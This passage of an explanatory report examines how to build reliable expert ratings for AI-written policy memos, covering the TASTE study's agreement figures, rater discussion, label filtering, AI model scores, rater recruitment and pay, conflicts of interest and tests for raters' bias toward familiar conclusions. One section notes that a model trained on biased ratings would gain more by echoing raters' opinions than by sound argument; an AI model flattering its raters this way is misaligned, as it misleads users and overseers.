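| All | 53% of 328 | 49% of 285 |

Across all judgments, agreement was close to chance before discussion and no better afterwards. Only the judgments researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion were clearly better than chance, at 68%.

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but this combines the effect of discussion with the effect of dropping four fifths of the judgments. Among strong-confidence judgments alone, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. With so few comparisons, a nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

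Researchers could also revise their confidence, so the strong-confidence judgments after discussion were not all the same ones as before. Discussion may have improved their scores, or it may have helped them recognise which scores deserved confidence. For example, a researcher whose partner raised a good objection might have kept the same score but lowered their confidence to medium. That would help explain why agreement fell among the less confident judgments. In that case, a developer should use discussion to find the reliable ratings, and shouldn't assume that an unsure rater's revised score is better than the first.

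Seven researchers reported strong confidence in judgments after discussion, and all seven agreed with outsiders more often on those judgments than on their first scores. But one of them supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that person's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six had between two and eight comparisons each.

If discussion only evened out individual errors, averaging the partners' first scores should work just as well and would save an hour of talk for every 15 proposals. Baig and colleagues tried this, and the averages agreed with the other pair only 57% of the time. They conclude that discussion adds information that the first scores lacked. This is plausible because a partner can point out a sentence that the other person skipped, whereas averaging leaves half the resulting error in the score. But the test of averaging had only 44 comparisons, and it doesn't separate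 the effects of talking and taking a second look. In LMCA, Emery Cooper's scores moved much closer to the group's when she rechecked them alone. A developer could separate the two effects by having half the raters discuss the memos while the other half reread them for the same amount of time.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by main cause, so the shares are approximate. The last column has suggestions for how a developer could address the same problem with policy memos.

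| Main cause | Share | Possible remedy for memos |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Discussion, or a second reading |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Give all raters the same background facts |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Score clarity separately |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Say in the rubric how much this counts |
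| They had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would work elsewhere | 23% | Ask for probabilities separately |
| They valued importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Score each quality separately |
| Other | 19% | |

More careful reading, better background information or clearer instructions could settle the first four kinds of disagreement, which make up 37% of the total. Another 44% come from different expectations and values, and these disagreements can persist however carefully people read. In one case, a researcher favoured a simple first project on whether jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces. Her partner thought this was unoriginal and preferred another proposal. By the end they understood each other's reasons, but their rankings had hardly changed.

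Experts could disagree about whether to approve a release, and a developer who pushed them towards a common score would lose information about why they differ.

Discussion can't correct a mistake that both partners make. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of AI policy specialists wrongly assume the bill covers free downloads. If they are paired at random, both partners will share the assumption in 64% of pairs, and talking will probably make them more confident in it. In another 32%, one partner will know better and can correct the other. A developer can improve these odds by pairing a policy specialist with a lawyer who has read the bill.

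Differing empirical expectations were the largest cause of disagreement, so Baig and colleagues recommend organising future ratings around researchers' narrower areas of expertise. This should reduce factual errors, but it may not raise agreement. Among the Norwegian grant reviewers, those chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed more than the others.

### Delphi, IDEA and the pressure to conform

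Organisations have used structured discussion to collect expert estimates for decades. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed one such method, *Delphi*, in the 1950s. The experts answer separately, without meeting. An organiser then sends everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague or change one's mind without embarrassment.

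The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds conversation. Experts research a question and answer it privately, see the group's answers, and discuss why the answers differ. They then answer privately again, and the organiser averages the second answers. The discussion lets experts share evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but they don't have to reach a consensus. Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar, but researchers in a pair always knew whose opinion they were arguing against, and the final labels came from individual researchers' scores instead of an average.

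People in groups can conform even when they can see that the group is wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines was as long as another. People almost never got this wrong alone, but when everyone else in the room, all secretly working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time. The quality of a policy memo is much less obvious than the length of a line, so raters may give way more easily. But raters can ask each other for reasons, and in a pair neither rater is outnumbered.

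Seeing other people's answers can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students the same factual questions several times and let some of them see others' estimates in between. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. This is a problem for TASTE's filter, which keeps the judgments that people feel sure of after talking to someone else. The check against the other pair offers some protection, because a belief that one pair had talked itself into would usually fail that check.

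Other evidence favours discussion. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people at a live event questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The results may differ because these participants could exchange reasons, while the students saw only numbers. The groups also worked separately, so one group's mistake couldn't spread to the others.

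For the release-approval memo, a developer could therefore set up several separate pairs of raters, each combining different views of the bill, and have partners exchange reasons before revealing their scores. Each rater should then revise their score alone and write down the reason for any change. If a rater moves from 2 to 4 because their partner showed them a passage they had missed, the developer can trust the new score more. If the rater moved only because the partner seemed certain, the first score better reflects their judgment. The developer should keep both scores and the reason.

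### From a difference of opinion to 92 clear pairs

Baig and colleagues used the judgments with the highest agreement to build a test for AI models. They kept a judgment only if the researcher had strong confidence in it after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Requiring this gap raised agreement with the other pair from 68% to 83% on proposals for the same question, but it left only 18 of the 285 comparisons.

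To get more pairs of proposals, the study also compared proposals for different questions, since researchers had scored everything on the same scale. Often no researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so for each proposal the study drew one score at random from the other pair of researchers who had rated it, then compared the two scores. Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement on these proposal pairs from 64% to 79%.

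The combined set had 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The drawn scores were tied on seven of these pairs. On the other 85, they agreed with the labels 77% of the time, and this became the estimate of human performance. Other ways of choosing which pairs to remove gave estimates between 70% and 82%. Without the four most common proposals, the estimate was about 70%.

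Baig and colleagues also report a more conventional estimate of 83%, which uses only the 50 of the 92 pairs for which another researcher scored both proposals. It matches the 83% for the 18 comparisons above only by coincidence. The 77% estimate is probably a little low, because it often compares scores from two people who use the scale differently. For example, a harsh researcher may give the better proposal a 2 while a lenient one gives the worse proposal a 3.

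### What filtering leaves out

Each of the 92 labels records a case in which one researcher saw a large difference in quality and felt sure about it. But legislators most want advice when experts are divided or unsure. A model could always pick an excellent memo over a poor one and still be no help with two defensible memos that recommend opposite votes.

Filtering by confidence also changes whose judgment counts. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four of the ten researchers supplied none. The most confident raters on release approval may be those who have campaigned for or against it, so dropping everyone else's ratings could remove the people who see merit on both sides. A developer should count the labels from each rater, and could keep the most confident third of each person's judgments instead of everything marked "strong".

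For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores for soundness, and dropped those with middling averages. These rules excluded any paper whose reviewers split evenly between "sound" and "flawed". They then extracted the research proposal from each remaining paper and removed unreliable extractions, which left 1,099 proposals, about 3% of the original number.

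Clear cases can still expose a serious fault. Under standard instructions, the 12 AI models that Ho and colleagues tested approved an average of 74% of the proposals with low soundness scores. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 20% of the weak proposals but recognised only 36% of the sound ones. An adviser that fails on clear cases is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones, but passing the clear cases is much weaker evidence that it will be reliable.

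A developer can use the clear cases as a first test and keep the contested ones in a separate set. If three of four experts prefer memo A, the data should record three out of four, along with their reasons, instead of just marking A as better. TASTE's pairs could be divided this way. Most of the outside scores supported the label on 63 pairs and contradicted it on 16. The scores were evenly divided on six more and tied on seven.

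### How AI models did on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 matched the label most often, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro least often, at 41%. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Nine of the models came out after Fable 5, in June and July 2026, and the best of them, Kimi K3, scored 59%.

The same models can do much better at related tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August 2026 but got only 51% on TASTE. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured research judgment by results instead of expert preference. AI models designed experiments for eight research problems, a separate AI system ran them, and the score depended on how much computing power a model needed to match the best human expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval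 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments with feedback differs from choosing between written proposals, but the contrast raises the question of whether low TASTE scores come from the models' poor judgment or from labels that reflect a few people's tastes.

Noisy labels don't seem to fully explain why models disagree with the labels. Even on the 63 pairs where outside researchers supported the label, Fable 5 matched it only 64% of the time. Models also often rewarded a proposal for how closely it answered the research question, which the rubric prohibited. On the 18 pairs of proposals for the same question, Fable 5 matched 31% of the labels when it saw the question and 47% when it didn't. Some models also changed their answers considerably when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

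The comparison with human performance isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner and each model worked alone. A score above 77% is also possible. If two raters are equally accurate, make independent errors and agree 77% of the time, the earlier formula implies that a perfect judge could match about 87% of the labels.

### What averaging can and cannot do

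Averaging more raters keeps every memo in the data, including the contested ones. If one rater's scores have reliability $\rho$, the *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of $k$ similar raters:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

The reason is that whatever the raters see in common stays in the average, while independent errors partly cancel, so their variance falls to $1/k$ of its original size. With an invented reliability of 0.30 for one rater, four raters reach

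$$\frac{4 \times 0.30}{1 + 3 \times 0.30} = \frac{1.2}{1.9} \approx 0.63,$$

and ten reach 0.81. Reaching 0.90 would take 21. The first few extra raters therefore help the most. The formula fits the intelligence reports discussed earlier quite well. From the figure of 0.366 for one rater, it predicts 0.63 for three, and the measured value was 0.608.

Reliability also limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose an AI judge gave each memo exactly the score it would get from an unlimited panel of such raters. The labels used to test the judge would still contain individual errors, so its correlation with them couldn't exceed $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. This limit is 0.55 with labels from one rater, 0.79 with four and 0.90 with ten. A correlation of 0.50 with one expert's labels may therefore be close to the limit, while the same correlation with the average of ten experts would be a poor result.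 The estimated ceiling of 85 for LMCA has the same basis.

A judge at this limit predicts the panel's rating perfectly, but the panel may be wrong. As before, a rating is the memo's real quality $q$, plus an error $b$ that all the raters share, plus an individual error $e$. The reliability of 0.30 reflects both $q$ and $b$, because both make raters agree. Suppose quality accounts for 20% of the variation in one rater's scores, shared error for 10% and individual error for 70%, and the three are unrelated. These figures are also invented. The last column shows how well the average rating would then track real quality.

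| Raters | Reliability | Highest correlation with the labels | Correlation of the labels with real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Averaging ratings cancels only the errors that differ from one rater to the next. With unlimited raters, the average would be perfectly reliable, but a third of its remaining variation would still come from errors the raters share.

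Mixing different kinds of raters can reduce shared error. Suppose the ten raters are five AI policy specialists and five superforecasters, and each group has its own shared error, as large as before but unrelated to the other group's. The two errors partly cancel, and the correlation between the panel's rating and real quality rises from 0.74 to 0.79. But measured agreement falls, because a specialist's ratings and a superforecaster's ratings are now correlated only through the memo's real quality. A developer who chose the panel with the highest agreement would pick the ten similar raters and get worse labels.

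## Finding and paying for qualified raters

A panel of five AI policy specialists and five superforecasters would suit the release-approval memo, but the specialists would be hard to hire. Recruitment companies now supply AI developers with thousands of lawyers, doctors and engineers, and with people who have worked in government. Few of these recruits probably know much about AI regulation, and many of the people who know it best work for organisations it would affect.

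### Why few people qualify

To judge the memo well, a rater needs to know about law, model testing and how companies decide when to release a model. Someone who has regulated medicines may know how a new agency hires staff but not how a company looks for dangerous abilities in a model. All ten of TASTE's raters worked in AI safety, but Baig and colleagues still had this problem because some proposals fell outside the raters' areas.

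Good specialists also have little free time. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, posted a job listing titled *Political Analyst* in about November 2025. It wanted 20 to 30 hours a week, including two or three fixed four-hour sessions. Few people could combine this with a full-time job, so such terms favour freelancers and people between jobs.

Many employers reduce the pool further by requiring staff to get permission for paid outside work, and governments often have stricter rules. Mercor's terms prohibit raters from using any employer's confidential information, so an official couldn't draw on an unpublished draft regulation. The company also turns away applicants on two common US work permits, the H-1B for skilled foreign workers and STEM OPT for recent foreign graduates in technical fields.

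Together, these limits can leave few specialists available. As an invented example, suppose 300 people in a country have worked seriously on release approval. Half can't accept outside pay, and a third of the rest work for companies the law would cover. If a quarter of the remaining 100 agree to help, the developer has 25 specialists.

### Raters with a stake in the answer

People in AI policy often move between government, research and industry. In *Head of US Policy*, the AI policy think tank GovAI mentions that its former staff include senior policymakers and senior employees of AI companies. A rater may therefore have worked for one side of the debate, or hope to.

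In *Government & Public Policy Expert*, a listing from about July 2026, Mercor invites applications from civil servants and think tank staff, but also from people who work for advocacy groups, trade associations and companies' government affairs teams. These people know how bills work in practice, and some of them are employed to influence bills.

The company buying the ratings may also have a stake in the advice. Mercor places tens of thousands of experts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). A release-approval law would regulate all three. If one of them trained an AI to advise on such laws, it would be paying people to rate advice about its own regulation. Raters who want more work might avoid giving high scores to memos the company would dislike, even if nobody asked them to.

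Forum AI, a company that evaluates how AI models handle politics and other contested subjects, offers independent evaluation because, it argues in *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, AI companies can't objectively grade their own models. But its customers include AI companies, according to HumanX's *Campbell Brown*, a conference profile of Forum AI's chief executive. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* reports that the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI company, invested in it. Mercor's *Government Affairs Specialist* lists the economist Larry Summers, one of Forum AI's first experts, as an investor in Mercor. These ties don't prove bias, but a developer should ask about such ties before relying on a supplier's independence.

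Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would remove many of the people who have seen how companies make release decisions. It seems better to record each rater's employer, funding, investments and public positions, and to decide for each question who should rate it. An engineer at an AI company can reliably say whether anyone can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but is a poor choice as the only judge of how much delay companies should accept.

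### What companies pay

Mercor claims on its website that it pays an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total (Fortune, 2026). If both figures are right, its experts work about 23,000 hours a day. Rating 1,000 memos with four raters each, at half an hour per rating, would take 2,000 hours, less than a tenth of one day's total. Plenty of expert hours are therefore for sale, but the figures give little indication of how many come from people who understand AI policy.

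Mercor's listings have included bankers, lawyers, linguists, astronomers and football commentators. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for this kind of work. Its pay figures come from Bloomberg, and the highest matches the top of a wide range in a listing for lawyers, OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026). Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor, gives its rate for professional consultants in *work AT the leading edge of ai*. The rate for AI safety is a median from *The AI Training Rate Card*, based on job listings in the four weeks to December 4, 2026. Its publisher, AITraining.jobs, earns referral fees from such jobs. All the rates in the table are advertised, and people may earn less.

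| Field | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | $140 to $400 | OpenTrain AI |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| AI safety and attempts to make models misbehave | $90 (median, jobs open to US residents) | AITraining.jobs |
| Professional consulting | $60 | Surge AI |
| Government and public policy | $50 to $60 | Mercor |

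Pay for similar work varies widely between companies. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

Mercor has also offered policy experts $40 to $80 an hour in its *Public Policy Expert* listing, from about August 2025, and economists and political scientists $50 to $100 in its *Social Science Expert* listing. The work in its July 2026 listing is similar to rating the release-approval memo. Recruits write and review decision memos and analyses of bills, grade AI answers, and explain in writing what is wrong with them. They need at least three years' experience in government, public policy or regulatory affairs. Mercor doesn't ask for knowledge of AI policy or a forecasting record, so a developer who needs either would have to screen for it.

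A leading AI policy specialist would probably want more than $60 an hour, though there is no published rate for such specialists. Some may prefer to work through their own institution. Scholars at CSIS, a Washington think tank, worked with the data company Scale AI on tests of how AI models handle foreign policy decisions, described in CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*.

Screening costs money too. For *Public Policy Expert*, Mercor used a paid three-hour trial to see whether applicants could follow a project's guidelines. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, giving 100 candidates a similar trial would cost $45,000. A developer could learn more from the trial by including a bill and a memo that misdescribes it, to see which candidates notice the error.

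### What a set of ratings costs

TASTE's raters worked through nine groups of five research questions. For each group, four researchers spent 90 minutes rating alone and 60 minutes discussing, which makes

$$9 \times 4 \times 2.5 = 90 \text{ hours}.$$

Baig and colleagues got 92 usable pairs of proposals, about one for each hour of work. They say they paid professional rates. At $150 an hour, the ratings would have cost $13,500. Rating a proposal individually took only about six minutes, but discussion added two thirds to the time, and the filters then removed most of the judgments.

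Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes per rating. At that pace, the 2,140 ratings in LMCA's August 2026 release would have taken between 180 and 535 hours and cost roughly $27,000 to $80,000 at the same hourly rate. Memos would take longer to rate, especially if raters checked them against the bill.

The table gives the cost of rating 1,000 memos, using invented inputs. Each rating takes 30 minutes except in the last row, and raters earn $150 an hour.

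| Plan | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Four raters per memo | 2,000 | $300,000 |
| Ten raters per memo | 5,000 | $750,000 |
| Four raters, plus discussion in the same proportion as TASTE | 3,333 | $500,000 |
| Four raters who need an hour per memo | 4,000 | $600,000 |

A developer who hires through a platform also pays the platform. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to its contractors. At that ratio, $300,000 in contractor pay would cost the buyer about $430,000 to $500,000.

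The project may run out of specialists' time before it runs out of money. If the 25 specialists from the earlier example did all the rating, each would work 80 hours under the four-rater plan and 200 under the ten-rater plan. At four hours a week, the ten-rater plan would take almost a year. Having superforecasters do half the ratings would halve the specialists' hours.

### More memos or more raters

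For training a reward model, buying one rating of each of 4,000 memos is usually better than buying four ratings of each of 1,000 memos, which would cost the same. The model learns patterns across all the memos, so errors in individual ratings partly cancel even if each memo has only one rating. The larger set also contains arguments that the smaller one would lack.

A simple case makes this precise. Suppose the reward model predicts ratings by adding up a fixed number of measured features of each memo. The error that comes from having limited data is then roughly proportional to

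$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of memos and $k$ the number of ratings for each. Individual rating errors have variance $\sigma^2$. Some differences between memos affect all raters but don't show up in the model's features, and these have variance $\tau^2$. Additional raters reduce only the individual errors, while additional memos reduce the effect of both. With $\sigma^2 = 0.7$ and $\tau^2 = 0.1$ (invented values) and 4,000 ratings in total, four ratings per memo give 38% more error than one, and ten ratings give more than twice as much.

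The answer changes if each new memo is expensive to prepare. If preparation costs $c_0$ per memo and each rating costs $c$, the best number of raters is about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 c_0}{\tau^2 c}}.$$

Suppose a lawyer spends an hour writing a fact sheet for each memo, and each rating takes half an hour at the same hourly cost. With the values above, the formula gives 3.7, so the developer should use about four raters per memo. But if one fact sheet about the bill serves 20 memos, the formula gives less than one, and a single rating per memo is best again.

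Large neural networks follow this formula only loosely, and they can memorise individual mistakes. The extra memos must make different arguments, because the model would learn little from 4,000 rewordings of the same few. The developer should assign memos to raters at random and have a second person rate some of them, to measure how reliable the ratings are and how harsh each rater is.

A test set generally needs more raters per memo, but if the goal is to find out which of two AI judges is better, the money is still better spent on more comparisons. Suppose one judge picks the better memo 75% of the time and the other 65%, each human rater is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. With one human label per comparison, the judges will match the labels 65% and 59% of the time, so the difference between them shrinks from 10 points to 6. The table shows three ways to divide 1,200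 ratings, using the majority verdict when a comparison has several raters.

| Comparisons | Raters for each | Correct labels | Measured lead | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 80% | 6.0 points | 1.9 points | 3.2 |
| 400 | 3 | 90% | 7.9 points | 3.2 points | 2.4 |
| 240 | 5 | 94% | 8.8 points | 4.2 points | 2.1 |

More raters make the difference larger but leave too few comparisons to measure it well.

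The extra raters become worthwhile when the developer wants to measure an AI judge's accuracy or find where it goes wrong. A judge that is right 90% of the time would match a single rater's label only 74% of the time. In 69% of the mismatches, the judge would be right and the label wrong. Using the majority verdict of five raters would reduce that share to 36%. As AI judges improve, more of the apparent mistakes found with single labels will be rater errors.

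The 4,000 ratings could reasonably be divided by having five people rate each of 200 test memos, and using the other 3,000 ratings for 2,700 training memos, with 300 of them rated twice. This costs the same $300,000 as rating 1,000 memos four times each. Ideally, the people who rate the test memos would be different from those who rate the training memos, so that a model can't score well just by imitating the raters it was trained on.

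### Sending experts only the disputed labels

Another way to save money is to have cheaper raters label everything and experts check only the doubtful cases. Researchers at Bridgewater, the investment firm behind AIA Forecaster, tried this on six tasks that involve sorting or trimming documents, such as deciding whether a news article would interest a professional investor. Thinking Machines, the AI company that supplied their training software, published their account in June 2026 as *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*.

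The researchers first bought labels from non-experts, but models trained on them did poorly, and the researchers found that many labels were wrong. To find the errors, they trained a model on those labels and had it label the same documents again. An expert decided the cases where the two labels differed, because the researchers reasoned that if a model couldn't match a label it had been trained on, either the case was hard or the label was a mistake.

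The final model agreed with Bridgewater's investors on 84.7% of documents in a separate test set, compared with 78.2% for the best general-purpose model tested, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The general-purpose models in the comparison, such as GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest.

It's unclear how much of the gain came from the experts' corrections, because the study doesn't report how many labels they reviewed or how well the final training method would have worked with uncorrected labels. The training method mattered a great deal, as a simpler version reached only 73.5%. The experts also helped in a cheaper way, by writing instructions for the general-purpose models and redefining some of the categories. This raised the models' average from about 50%, with a bare description of each task, to the mid-70s. A developer should probably try better instructions before paying for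 thousands of labels.

The method's main weakness is that it misses errors the non-expert raters share. If they all assume that the release-approval bill covers free downloads, the model will learn this assumption and reproduce their labels, so no expert will see those cases. In an invented example, non-experts label 1,000 memos as sound or unsound and get 200 wrong, 120 through random slips and 80 by misreading the bill.

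| | Labels | Sent to an expert | Errors left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Misreadings of the bill | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Correct labels | 800 | 105 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 105 |

An expert reviews 200 of the memos in 100 hours, instead of all of them in 500, and the number of errors falls by almost half. But the share of errors that are misreadings of the bill rises from 40% to 71%. A model trained on the corrected labels would learn the misreading more clearly, because less random error obscures it.

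The developer can guard against this by also sending experts a random sample of the undisputed labels. In the example, a sample of 50 would take 25 hours and have a 99% chance of including at least one misreading. Once an expert notices the misreading, the developer can search for every memo that makes the same claim. The sample helps only if the expert checks the bill, because the four specialists who relied on memory would have approved the wrong labels.

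### AI judges trained to rate like experts

Forum AI uses a small number of prominent experts and has AI judges copy their ratings. Its *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data* argues that thousands of contract workers can evaluate technical answers, but political and personal questions call for leading experts, whose time is "limited and expensive". Besides Summers, the company has named the historian Niall Ferguson and the former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy among its experts. They are well known and represent different political views, but reputation is weak evidence of accurate judgment, as Tetlock's early research on political experts showed.

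The company describes its process as follows.

1. Experts explain in long interviews how they would examine an answer, and staff turn this into criteria.
2. The experts apply the criteria to real answers from AI models. Staff revise the criteria until the experts' ratings are consistent.
3. Staff adjust AI judges to match both the experts' ratings and the reasoning behind them.
4. People review the hardest cases.

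Forum AI's account of the method gives no results. According to AIChief, the company aims for about 90% consensus between its AI judges and its experts and reportedly achieves it. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with one another and how much agreement chance would produce. For example, if experts and judges each approved 90% of answers, 90% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.44.

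TASTE gives some independent evidence on how well AI models learn from examples of expert judgment. Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' preferences and asked them to predict others. When the models already had the rubric, examples helped some, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. An AI judge of policy memos could similarly learn that a certain expert favours licensing and predict that expert's scores without assessing the arguments. More time to reason didn't reliably help either. Claude Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, but it was the only model that improved both when comparing proposals and when scoring them individually.

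An AI judge also copies mistakes that its experts share, and reviewing only hard cases won't reveal those mistakes in cases that seem easy to both the judge and the experts. Forum AI acknowledges that its judges capture "the central tendency of expert judgment", so they may mark down a correct argument that most of the experts missed. A developer who uses such a judge should keep paying experts to rate a random sample of new memos, including ones the judge rates with confidence, and have someone check those memos against the bill.

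## Testing whether experts reward sound reasoning or familiar conclusions

An AI judge can also copy its experts' preference for certain conclusions, and ordinary ratings don't show whether the experts have such a preference. A developer can test for one by writing memos in which the recommendation varies independently of the quality of the argument. Psychologists and economists have run similar experiments on professionals since the 1970s. In most of them, the conclusion affected how the professionals assessed the reasoning, but judges interpreting laws are an important exception.

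### The crossed test

The test needs four memos about the release-approval bill. Two recommend voting for it and two against. In each pair, one memo is sound and the other contains a planted flaw.

The flaw should be equally useful to both sides, and misreading which models the bill covers works well. A memo for the bill can falsely state that models offered as free downloads would need approval, and conclude that the bill would prevent releases that can't be withdrawn. A memo against it can make the same false statement and conclude that the bill would burden volunteers who share models for free. The sound versions describe the coverage correctly and argue only from the bill's effects on models that companies sell. Any rater can find the error by reading the bill's definitions.

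A few weeks before the test, the developer asks raters for their views on release approval, among questions about other policies so that they don't guess the purpose. Each rater then reads one of the four memos, chosen at random, because anyone who saw two would realize what was being tested. Each rater can also rate one memo from each of several similar sets about other bills.

The raters should include equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the bill. A memo recommending the bill has a familiar conclusion for a supporter and an unfamiliar one for an opponent, so each memo's scores count in both the familiar and unfamiliar columns of the results. If the memos for the bill happen to be better written, that raises the scores in both columns equally. The mean scores below are invented.

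| | Conclusion the rater already holds | Conclusion the rater doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Flawed argument | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The effect of the reasoning is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the conclusion is the average difference between the columns:

$$\text{reasoning} = \frac{(4.2-3.6)+(3.4-2.6)}{2} = 0.7, \qquad \text{conclusion} = \frac{(4.2-3.4)+(3.6-2.6)}{2} = 0.9.$$

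These raters reward good reasoning, but they reward agreement more. A flawed memo with a familiar conclusion scores 3.6, while a sound memo with an unfamiliar one scores 3.4. A model trained on such scores would gain more from matching its raters' opinions than from correcting its arguments, and training can amplify the raters' preference for agreement. The flaw lowers a familiar memo's score by only 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for an unfamiliar one, which might mean that raters read less carefully when they agree with a memo.

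Small tests can measure the two main effects but not these finer differences. If scores within each of the four groups have a standard deviation of 1 point (also invented) and $N$ independent ratings are divided equally among the groups, each main effect has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 ratings this is 0.2, so an effect of 0.9 would be easy to detect. At half an hour per rating and $150 an hour, the test would cost $7,500. The flawed familiar memo scores only 0.2 points higher than the sound unfamiliar one, and it would take about 800 ratings for that gap to reach two standard errors. It would take about 1,600 for the difference between how much the flaw lowers a familiar memo's score and how much it lowers an unfamiliar one's.

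In some fields almost everyone holds the same view, so the developer can't find enough opponents. *The Theory-Ladenness of Data* describes an experiment in which researchers created the beliefs themselves, by giving one group evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another group evidence that they were warm-blooded. Each group came to believe strongly in its theory, and the researchers could then study how that belief affected people's judgment of data. A developer could similarly write background briefings about a bill in a fictional country, half of them favourable and half not, and assign them to raters at random. Supporters and opponents would then have the same knowledge and experience on average. But an opinion formed that morning is probably easier to set aside than one a rater has defended for ten years, so this test may understate the problem.

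### Scientists reviewing other scientists

The best-known experiment of this kind is small, but an accidental typing error made it more informative. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a short manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology, which relies heavily on rewards to change what people do. The manuscript described a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity later makes them less interested in it. Critics of behaviourism thought it did, but behaviourists firmly denied this. Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. Some then saw results that favoured the behaviourist view, others saw the same graph with two labels swapped so that it opposed that view, and another group saw no results.

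Mahoney got 67 reviews back. The scores in the table run from 0 to 6.

| | Results supported the reviewers' view | Results opposed it | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Reviewers who noticed the typing error | 3 of 12 | 10 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The manuscript contained the mistaken claim that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Most reviewers who disliked the results noticed this, and most who liked them didn't. Few of those who saw no results noticed it, which suggests that unwelcome results made reviewers search harder. However, the reviewers who saw no results lacked one clue, a table in the results showing twelve children.

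The groups were tiny, so the true differences could be much smaller. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' opinions from the journal they worked for instead of asking them. Two more groups saw ambiguous results, followed by a discussion that interpreted them either for or against the behaviourist view. The conclusion made almost no difference there, with average methodology scores of 2.5 and 2.7. A memo's recommendation is more like such a discussion than like a graph, which is a reason to doubt that the main result carries over to policy advice. But the reviewers wanted to reject most of these papers anyway, so the discussion had little chance to make a difference.

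Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiment is almost exactly a crossed test. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study, he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics asking them to evaluate a hypothetical experiment on telepathy. Koehler varied the experiment's quality, for example whether the judges knew which answers were correct, and separately varied whether it found evidence of telepathy. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied. Both groups rated experiments higher when the results matched their beliefs. The sceptics did so somewhat more, though that difference could be due to chance.

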